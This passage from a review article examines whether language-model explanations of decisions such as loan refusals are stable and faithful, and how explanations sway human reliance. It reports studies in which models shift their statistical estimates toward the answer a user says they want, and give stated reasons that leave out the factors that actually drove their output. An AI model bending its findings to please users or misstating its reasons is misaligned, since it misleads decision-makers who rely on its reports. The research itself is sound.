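Combining three to five runs made the answers more consistent. For GPT-4o-mini, the average strength of the majority in classification tasks rose from about 82% to 91%. Majority voting works well for labels such as "positive" or "negative" but is harder to apply to rationales, because someone must first decide which rationales give the same reason.

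### Small changes to the input

In all these tests, the case stayed the same. In practice, a clerk may correct a typing error or add an irrelevant note before running a case again, and a robust explanation would stay the same despite such changes. Two 2026 studies from Workday, both with Guilin Zhang as first author, examined the effect of such changes on explanations, but neither tested people.

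Zhang, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, asked four open models to explain a shop's product recommendations, using the shopping histories of 20 fictional customers. They then altered each history in five ways, each at five levels of severity: adding random items, shuffling the order, adding items from categories the customer rarely viewed, replacing some of the activity, and deleting details. After each change, the models explained the same recommendation again.

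The team scored the similarity of the two explanations from 0 to 1 by combining shared words, shared keywords, similar phrasing and length. The average was 0.51, with the two smallest models scoring 0.49 and the largest 0.53. Workday's *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, an article about the study, concludes that the models substantially rewrote their explanations even after trivial changes.

The experiment doesn't establish that the changes caused the rewriting. The paper reports no test in which a model explained the same unaltered history twice, and it doesn't give the temperature. A model that rarely repeats its own wording would score well below 1 even if the history stayed the same. This is a serious possibility because the average score was almost the same after the mildest changes (0.533) as after the most severe (0.524), which could replace half of a customer's activity. If the changes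 had caused most of the rewriting, bigger changes would probably have caused more of it.

The score also depends heavily on wording. "Existing debt is too high" and "the applicant already owes too much" give the same reason but share only the word "too". Some of the changes were also relevant, since a customer who has moved from buying electronics to buying sports equipment should get a different explanation. Workday acknowledges that consistency isn't always the right goal, that the study used only shopping data, and that the article's workplace examples were untested.

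The other study concerns feature-importance explanations of models that classify text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, scored each word by removing it and measuring the fall in the model's confidence (NLP stands for natural language processing):

importance of a word = confidence with the full text − confidence without the word.

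If a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive, and 60% confident once the word "brilliant" is removed, that word gets an importance score of 0.30. The team then introduced typing errors, deleted or shuffled words, substituted synonyms, or translated the text into German and back, and checked whether the most important word had changed. The language models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling can't account for the differences.

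Across 64,800 cases, the top word changed 47% of the time for two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, and 12.5% of the time for the four language models from the shopping study. For the largest of those four, it changed 8.3% of the time. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, the top word changed about 47% of the time for the older models and between 7.5% and 13.3% of the time for the language models.

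For the older models, deleting words had the largest effect, changing the top word in 83% of cases. For the language models, shuffling words changed the top word slightly more often (22%) than deleting them did (20%). Deletion can remove the top word itself, which makes a change unavoidable. Synonyms and translation changed the top word in only about 2–3% of cases for either group. The language models have at least 50 times as many parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), so their advantage may come from size as well as design.

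Despite its title, the paper does not measure user trust. It mentions that auditors objected when correcting a typing error changed the reason for a risk flag, but gives no data on how often this happened or what the auditors did about it.

The same four language models look fragile in the study that compared the wording of entire rationales, and fairly robust in the one that compared only the top word in a calculated explanation. A lender that wants to know whether its main reason for refusal stays the same after small changes would need to test that directly.

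### Hints about the desired answer

A user's request can also reveal the answer she wants. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether such cues change a model's conclusions from the same evidence. They created artificial price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, and built in an average price rise of 4.17% by the end of the period. Fourteen models analysed the data after one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine the effect of mergers on prices. The other two began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices".

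Each model analysed the data 15 or 30 times per request. Including a second version of the data, relabelled as shop revenue, the study produced 2,160 responses. The strongest models' estimates tended to move towards the answer the user wanted. When asked to show no increase, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave much lower estimates. These are averages over many runs, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the shifts.

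Allen and Peterson measured the effect of the negative request as

(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate.

A model that lowered its estimate from 2% to 0.5% would score 0.75. The models that were most accurate after the neutral request often shifted most. Allen and Peterson suggest that being able to see several ways of analysing the data, and to work out what a user means, may also make a model more responsive to the user's wishes.

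The measure could account for part of the pattern. A model that wrongly finds no effect after the neutral request has no effect left to reduce, so it can look perfectly resistant to pressure. Allen and Peterson also answer the possible objection that a helpful assistant should treat "I want to show" as an instruction to argue a case. They reply that a model can present its results sympathetically without changing the estimate.

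The study measured conclusions but did not compare the reasons for them. A lending manager who asks "Why should we refuse this applicant?" may be giving the system a similar cue, which could change the recommendation as well as the reasons.

### Whether the stated reasons drove the recommendation

A language model generates its rationale by the same process as its recommendation, and nothing in that process guarantees that the rationale will name the factors that influenced the recommendation. To test whether models' rationales were faithful, Pawar and colleagues changed the factors that the models had named.

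Pawar and colleagues gave the models two tasks. In the first, the models chose one of 13 financial advisors for each of 100 fictional clients, each described by 18 details. In the second, they rated the risk of 100 artificial chatbot requests from 1 to 5. Each request contained three or four of eight types of risk, such as a request for illegal advice. In both tasks, the models named three factors from a fixed list as the most influential. Pawar and colleagues count eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning before answering, so only five are distinct.

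Each factor received two scores:

- necessity = trials in which changing the factor changed the output ÷ all valid trials
- sufficiency = trials in which keeping only that factor preserved the output ÷ all valid trials

In the advisor task, the team tested necessity by replacing one detail with a very different value, such as an age at the other end of the scale. To test sufficiency, it kept one detail and replaced the other 17 with "unknown". In the risk task, it deleted one risky passage to test necessity and all the others to test sufficiency. The team ran three trials of each kind. If changing a client's age led to a different advisor in two of the three, the necessity score for age was 0.67.

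Both scores are needed because a factor can matter in different ways. Suppose a loan applicant has high debt and has recently changed jobs:

| How the system decides | Necessity of debt | Sufficiency of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses if either problem is present | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses only if both are present | 1 | 0 |

Under the first rule, lowering the debt changes nothing because the new job still leads to refusal. Under the second, lowering the debt reverses the refusal, but debt alone would not have caused it. Testing only whether debt was necessary for the refusal would wrongly suggest that it was irrelevant under the first rule.

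Pawar and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order in which a model listed its three factors with the order of the factors' scores. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring factors are swapped and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For random orders, it would average 0.

| Result, averaged over the eight model settings | Advisor choice | Risk rating |
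|---|---|---|
| Correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Unlisted factor beat the weakest listed one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Unlisted factor beat the weakest listed one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The order of the listed factors therefore carried only a little information about their influence, and the amount varied widely between models. In the risk task, the correlation between this order and necessity was 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

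The omission rates for advisor choice may be inflated. Each client had 15 unlisted details, and the test compared the highest-scoring of these with the lowest-scoring of the three listed ones. Each score came from only three trials, so one of the 15 could score higher by chance. A request in the risk task had at most one unlisted factor, which partly explains the lower rates there.

Across all clients, the models cited influential details more often. The correlation between how often they cited a detail and its average necessity was 0.903. The lists were therefore a better guide to what mattered in general than to what decided a particular case, which is what a manager dealing with one client needs to know. In the risk task, the models most often cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings.

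More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to list. In the advisor task, the share of lists that left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the listed factors didn't improve steadily.

These scores describe how the output responds to particular changes, not the calculations inside the model. A profile with 17 details marked "unknown" is also unlike any real client's, and a model may handle it unusually. Even so, the results show that reasons can become more consistent between runs without being faithful. Fixed names had cut the variation between runs by about three-quarters in the preliminary test, but the models still left out more influential factors when they used those names.

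## What a changed explanation says about the recommendation

A lending manager who sees an AI's reason for recommending refusal change between runs still has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. The change is evidence of error if explanations change more often when recommendations are wrong. If they change equally often for right and wrong recommendations, she can't use the change to judge whether this one is right.

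### How much doubt a change should add

Here is an invented example. A system makes 100 yes/no loan recommendations, 20 of them wrong. The manager runs every case again. All the recommendations stay the same, but the explanation changes in 60% of the wrong cases and 30% of the right ones:

| Recommendation | Explanation changed | Explanation unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
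| Right | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| **Share wrong** | 33% | 12.5% | 20% |

Before the second run, each recommendation had a 20% chance of being wrong. A changed explanation raises that to 12 in 36, or 33%, and an unchanged one lowers it to 8 in 64, or 12.5%. Bayes' rule gives the result for any other rates:

odds of error after a change = odds of error before × (rate of change when wrong ÷ rate of change when right).

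In the example, the odds that a recommendation is wrong start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Explanations change twice as often for wrong recommendations as for right ones, so a change doubles the odds to 0.5, or one wrong recommendation for every two right ones. If explanations changed 45% of the time for both, the chance of error after a change would still be 20%. If they changed more often for right recommendations, a change would be reassuring.

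In this example, recommendations whose explanations changed are still right two times out of three. A manager who rejected them all would discard 24 right ones to catch 12 wrong ones.

Following the system's advice on those 36 cases gives 24 correct decisions, so if all mistakes are equally serious, she should rely on her own judgement instead only if she would be right more than two-thirds of the time. Her general record may be a poor guide, because the cases where explanations change may also be harder for people. If she is right on 75% of all applications but only 60% of these, relying on her own judgement would give about 22 correct decisions instead of 24.

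### Whether wrong answers vary more

An organisation would have to measure the 60% and the 30% for its own system. Researchers have mostly measured slightly different things, such as how much a model varies in its answers or in the steps it takes to reach them.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied agents, which are language models that take several actions, such as searching for a document and reading it, before they answer. Four models each answered 200 factual questions ten times. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model used on a question and compared the error rates:

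| Model | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, one or two sequences | Wrong, four or more sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | 13.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 14.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 17.7% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.8% | 13.5% | 58.8% |

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are close to those in the invented example. But they come from ten runs and exclude questions with exactly three sequences, so a single change between two runs would be weaker evidence.

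Part of the link comes from difficulty, since a hard question can make a model both try more routes and get the answer wrong. Among questions that the four models usually answered correctly, the gap in accuracy fell to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. This matters to a manager only if she can already recognise the hard cases. If she can't, a changed explanation can still help her by indicating that a case may be hard.

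Mehta tracked the agents' actions and answers but not their stated reasons. An agent could read the same documents in every run and still give a different main reason each time.

*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread in final answers separately from the spread in the full text of the responses. Five models each attempted every problem five times. The researchers scored each measure by how accurate the remaining answers were as they set aside the problems with the most spread. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, spread in the answers was the better guide to accuracy for all five models, scoring 0.86–0.94 against 0.78–0.88 for spread in the text. On other problems, spread in the text was sometimes the better guide, as it was for Amazon Nova Premier on synthetic arithmetic. These results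 suggest that a changed recommendation should usually worry a manager more than a rewritten rationale. They are weaker evidence about a changed main reason, because a measure of whole texts also picks up changes in wording.

Chaudhury and colleagues also asked each model to compare its own solutions in pairs and rank them. On mathematics problems, answers tended to be wrong more often when the ranking was unstable, but right more often when the model had no clear favourite. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500, accuracy had a correlation of −0.37 with unstable rankings and 0.42 with the lack of a favourite. The researchers suggest that some problems have several good routes to the same answer, which would make varied reasoning harmless on those problems.

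*Cycles of Thought* (2024) comes closer to the manager's situation because it uses the explanations themselves to predict errors. The method samples several explanations, estimates how plausible each one is and which answer it supports, and combines the results into a confidence score. Across five datasets, the score predicted wrong answers better on average than four other confidence measures, particularly for GPT-4-Turbo and for complex questions such as legal ones. The models tested are now old. The score also mixes disagreement between answers with disagreement between explanations, so it doesn't give the error rate for a recommendation that stays the same while its reason changes.

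Feature-importance explanations may plausibly vary more between runs when the recommendation is wrong. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) examined LIME, which explains a prediction by altering the case slightly many times and fitting a simple model to the results. In most of the cases sampled, the scores varied less than they did at the nearest point where the model's prediction would switch. Predictions near such a point are often the most likely to be wrong. The link between unstable scores and errors can't be close for every model, though, since Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP explanations of confident predictions can change too.

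### Answers that are stable and wrong

Getting the same answer on every run is reassuring only to the extent that the model's errors vary between runs. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested this on a task with a known answer. Three models received a table of statistics showing how gene activity differed between two conditions, and had to select genes by a stated rule. Riasat ran each version of the task ten times and used Jaccard similarity (0 for no genes in common, 1 for identical lists) to compare the selections with those of DESeq2, a standard statistical program.

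| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select genes that pass a strict significance threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Select genes in a weaker, borderline range | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Choose the top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The models' outputs were almost identical across runs throughout. On the top-20 task, each model returned the same list in all ten runs, but Gemini's list matched the reference while GPT-5.2's was mostly wrong. Anyone who judged the lists by their stability would have rated all three models equally. This corresponds to the case in the loan example where the two rates are the same, so a rerun provides no information.

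In another version of the task, Claude returned 20 gene names in each run that weren't in the table. Together with its scores of zero, this could mean that it wasn't using the table at all, which is a different fault from bad judgement. The study used a single dataset and examined only the selections, not the reasons for them, so it shows that stable errors can happen but not how common they are in lending or hiring.

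In Mehta's results, when three runs gave the same answer, that answer was still wrong about 12–13% of the time for three of the models and 27% of the time for Gemini. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where it used no more than two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% for Llama. Claude was the most accurate of the four models, but someone looking for inconsistent behaviour would have missed a larger share of its mistakes than of Llama's.

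Training models to reason at length before answering may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model used reasoning. On MATH-500, a model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without it. Reasoning also made the model wrong less often, but it made the remaining errors harder to detect by rerunning the model.

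### When several reasons are valid

If an applicant's debt and short time in the job both count against them, a manager who sees one reason in the first run and the other in the second learns more about the applicant and has no cause to doubt the refusal.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, offer some evidence for this from content moderation. They gave one language model five sets of instructions, each with a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The five resulting agents decided whether to keep or remove each of 600 online comments and explained why. Wawer and Chudziak then compared the agents' agreement with how much human annotators had disagreed about the same comments, on a scale from 0 to 1:

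| Agents' decisions | Agents' reasons | Comments | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 118 | 0.351 |
| Same | Similar | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Different | 382 | 0.751 |
| Different | Similar | 76 | 0.782 |

People disagreed least about comments where the agents reached the same decision for different reasons. Wawer and Chudziak interpret this pattern as a sign of robustness, because independent reasons support one conclusion.

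Reruns of a single lending system don't offer the same support, because two runs with the same instructions will tend to share the same blind spots. The agents in the study were told to look at each comment from different angles, so if all five wanted to remove it, the comment may have been an obvious case. The study also measured human disagreement, not whether the decisions were correct, and only 24 comments fell into the group with the same decision and similar reasons.

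The reasons can also legitimately change after a lender retrains its model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, requires stable explanations from a single model but not identical ones from different models.

But a valid reason may still not be enough to act on, because it doesn't show whether either problem alone is enough for a refusal or whether it takes both. An applicant who hears only about the debt may spend a year paying it off and then be refused again because of the job.

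A system refuses an applicant, and its explanation gives an unpaid debt as the reason in one run and a short time in the job in another. If the manager knows that the applicant has already cleared the debt, she has good reason to override the refusal only if the short time in the job would not have caused it anyway. She can't tell from the different reasons whether it would have.

It can also be hard to tell whether a reason has changed. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), annotators with engineering-related degrees compared 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems. For each pair, two annotators judged whether both solutions used the same underlying approach, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. Loan rationales may be harder to compare, because phrases such as "financial instability" can refer to debt, employment or both.

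### Testing how far a recommendation holds

Managers often have no correct answer to check a recommendation against. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose examining the recommendation's "epistemic warrant" instead, meaning the range of reasonable versions of the decision over which it has support. They estimate this range with four kinds of test because nobody can observe it directly.

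Suppose a company asks a language model whether interviews or work samples are a better way to choose managers, and the model recommends work samples. The question is invented, but the tests would work like this:

| Test | What the model receives | Category if the answer reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question again | No warrant |
| Equivalent rewording | The options in the other order, or "which is worse?" | No warrant |
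| Refinement | The same question about HR managers | Conditional warrant |
| Extension | The same question about all employees, or about HR employees | Basic warrant |

The first test that a recommendation fails determines its category, and a recommendation that passes every test has strong warrant. The meaning of a reversal depends on the test. If the answer reverses when the same question is asked again, the company has no clear basis for preferring work samples. If it reverses for HR managers, the recommendation may still be sound for managers in general, but the company must find out what kind of manager it is hiring.

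Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions with two possible answers. They repeated each question ten times and also used about four rewordings, eight refinements and eight extensions. The number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. A single reversal is enough to fail a test, so the repetition test is strict. A model with a 5% chance of reversing its answer in each run would fail it about 40% of the time.

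The researchers checked the categories against 40 further questions, from fields such as hiring and sourcing, that experts had already sorted into the four levels. Five of the six models tested gave significantly higher categories to questions the experts had placed higher. But even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the experts' exact category only 60% of the time. On the original 100 questions, people also agreed more when a recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six models and too weak to be conclusive for Llama 3.1 8B.

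Asking a model how confident it is would not replace these tests. When asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat venue, two models reported 100% confidence in their answers but failed both the repetition and the rewording tests.

Vardi and Sedoc consider some reversals useful. When a model switches between two nearly equal options, the switching is a sign that the choice is close. They also acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could give the same wrong answer in every test and still have strong warrant for it, as Riasat's results suggest. Human agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct either, since people can share a mistake.

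These tests apply only to recommendations, not to the reasons given for them. If the manager saw two different reasons for the same refusal, the refusal would still have passed the repetition test so far. The reasons could help her choose refinements, though. If one run gives the applicant's short time in the job as the reason, she could ask whether the system would still refuse an applicant who had moved to a permanent post in the same profession.

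### What an explanation is worth to a decision-maker

An explanation can be informative without being useful, because it may not change what anyone should do. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, therefore measure its worth by the improvement in decisions it makes possible. They start from a standard definition in decision theory, which applies to any piece of information:

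value of information = expected result of the best action with the information − expected result of the best action without it.

The "best action" is the action a perfectly rational person would choose if she knew how often each outcome follows each piece of information. The value is therefore an upper limit on what a real manager could gain.

In the invented loan example, suppose the system recommends approving 100 loans, 20 of them wrongly, and explanations change at the same rates as before. A good loan earns the bank £1,000 and a bad one loses £3,000. If the manager knows nothing else about the applicants, her best choice without a rerun is to approve them all, which earns £20,000. With a rerun, she should approve only the 64 whose explanations stayed the same, because the other 36 would lose £12,000 in total. This earns £32,000, so the reruns are worth £12,000, or £120 per application.

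If a bad loan lost only £1,500, the 36 doubtful loans would make a total profit of £6,000. She should approve every loan whether or not its explanation changed, so the reruns would gain her nothing. The chance of error after a change is 33% whichever loss applies, but it should alter her decision only when the loss is larger.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation has no value for a perfectly rational person who already has the case details and the model's prediction. The software computes the explanation from those two things, so it can't contain anything new about the applicant. Explanations are useful to people who use the available information imperfectly. The £120 in the example exists only because the manager can't extract all the relevant information from the application herself.

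For this reason, Guo and colleagues calculate two more quantities. The "human-complementary value" is how much a rational person could gain from the case details beyond what people's own decisions already reflect. The "behavioural value" is how much people's decisions improve when they see the explanation, and it is negative if their decisions get worse.

They applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected, and their effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. In the other, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model improved their accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words improved it by 7,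 although random highlights contain no information about whether a review is deceptive.

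## What people do when they see one explanation

The lending manager entered the same application twice, and only then discovered that the system's reasons change. Most decision-makers enter a case once and read one explanation, so they never see the variation. The effect of an unstable system on them therefore depends on how a single explanation shapes their decisions.

### Fluent text as a sign of competence

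To check an explanation, the manager would have to look up the applicant's debts, compare them with the income and judge whether they justify a refusal. It is quicker to notice that the text is clear and uses the right vocabulary, conclude that the system is competent at lending decisions, and accept the recommendation. If she does this, she will accept a wrong refusal as easily as a right one, provided the explanation is well written.

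Psychologists call this kind of shortcut a peripheral cue. The term comes from Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, in which people who lack the motivation or ability to examine an argument judge it by its surface features. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to written explanations of AI output in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They hypothesise that fluent text makes readers more confident without making them check its content.

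If this is right, explanations should make people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. Longer explanations should persuade people more, even if the extra words don't help them spot errors. An explanation written for a different case should persuade them nearly as well as the real one.

Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of an explanation from a different case, but their readers were language models rather than people. A forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the SHAP scores behind 60 forecasts. The same two language models then estimated how large each forecast's error was, choosing from four ranges, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5:

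| Explanation shown | Correct estimates | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Confidence was slightly higher with either explanation and did not differ significantly between the real and mismatched ones. But the increase with the mismatched explanation was borderline (p = 0.051), so this is only weak evidence that an explanation's content doesn't matter.

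The researchers got a clearer result in another test, where they altered the past consumption figures to make the forecasts unreliable and asked the language models to identify the unreliable ones. The language models identified 30% of them without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The explanations accurately described how the forecasting model had used the false figures, which made the forecasts seem reasonable. They were faithful but incorrect, like the explanation of the loan refusal based on a mistyped income.

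People may react differently from language models. The closest evidence from people is Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, in which highlighting random words produced most of the improvement that highlighting informative words did.

### Longer explanations make people more confident

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 people in the United States in the two experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old.

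In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, participants scored about 0.6, and the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75–0.78. The explanations therefore did not convey much of the available information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

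Steyvers and colleagues also measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. They grouped the answers by confidence level and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share that were right|).

If people were 90% confident on average about a group of answers but only 60% of those answers were right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group would be 30 percentage points. People's calibration errors were larger than those of the models' internal probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

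The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose with length, but the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the nine-word ones.

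Wording that expressed doubt lowered participants' confidence. To estimate the effect of more honest wording, the researchers analysed only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability. For these responses, participants' confidence better predicted whether the model was right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

Participants gave the same answer as the model to 82% of the multiple-choice questions. This may have been sensible, because when their answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Accepting most of a system's advice can be the best policy for someone who is less accurate than the system.

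### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

Confidence ratings don't show what people will decide. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues measured the decisions of 320 online participants. Half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether students would pass a class. Each participant judged 20 cases after seeing GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants learned the right answer after every case.

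In a study by Marusich and colleagues, participants followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was smaller and only marginally significant with mildly persuasive text, and extremely persuasive text brought no further rise. The researchers had expected reliance to increase with persuasiveness, and suggest that participants may not have found the extreme versions convincing. Those versions often used exaggerated language, so readers may take fluent text as a sign of competence only when it sounds measured.

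Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Marusich and colleagues found in an unplanned analysis that explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This could easily leave accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong predictions by 5 percentage points. Over 100 cases, people would make 3.5 more correct decisions when the AI is right and 1.5 fewer when it is wrong, a net gain of only 2.

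Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, provide more detailed figures. They asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each participant assessed 12 images with and without an AI system that was right about 10 of them. Depending on the group, the AI's prediction came alone, with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, with similar images, or with an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how the AI's help changed accuracy, in percentage points:

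| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. They improved accuracy overall because the AI was usually right. If the effects were the same with a less accurate AI, written explanations would make decisions worse overall once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

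Poor explanations could still persuade people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable for the ones they rated low. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary of the study, adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that its two halves didn't match. Participants could see the uneven shape, but they may not have known that a harmless mole can look like that.

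Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose problems that their participants would struggle to check. They recruited high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

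| Explanation shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Full text of the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning texts persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether the answers are right. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong ones by 3.8. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was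 highest when participants saw no explanation.

Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, four per participant, so a difference of 3.8 points is about four judgements and could easily be chance. In this experiment, one-sided explanations mainly reduced underreliance and increased overreliance slightly at most. Arguments on both sides did best, since they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but this result also needs a larger test.

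Participants' ratings of helpfulness fit the competence-cue account better. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). They gave the ratings after making their judgements, though, so they may also have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

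According to Palod and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a trade report on the version of the study published in Nature Medicine, reports an improvement of 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and 17.7% with the prediction and a written explanation. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

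DHInsights reports that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had written explanations, whereas lay participants often became more confident in wrong answers. The closer match can be useful even if physicians' accuracy stays the same, because a physician who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a specialist.

Xu and colleagues also describe the physicians as resilient when the AI was wrong. This may be partly because the physicians rarely had a correct diagnosis to abandon, whereas lay participants started with an accuracy of about 70%, so wrong advice could spoil many correct answers. The two groups did different tasks, and Xu and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. When the AI was wrong, physicians and lay participants both did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an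 article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, states more cautiously that the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found that radiologists made more accurate diagnoses when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning with its advice. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief diagnosis.

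Some of that 7.2-point advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and in 15 when it gave a brief answer. Radiologists who accepted every diagnosis would have scored 5 points higher with the step-by-step version, whatever they thought of the reasoning. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience, the advantage was about the same size but no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

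Length alone is unlikely to explain the result. The lists of five diagnoses were longer than the step-by-step explanations (about 209 words against 189) but did not significantly improve accuracy. However, the first diagnosis listed was right only 65% of the time, so the lists' quality may have mattered more than their format.

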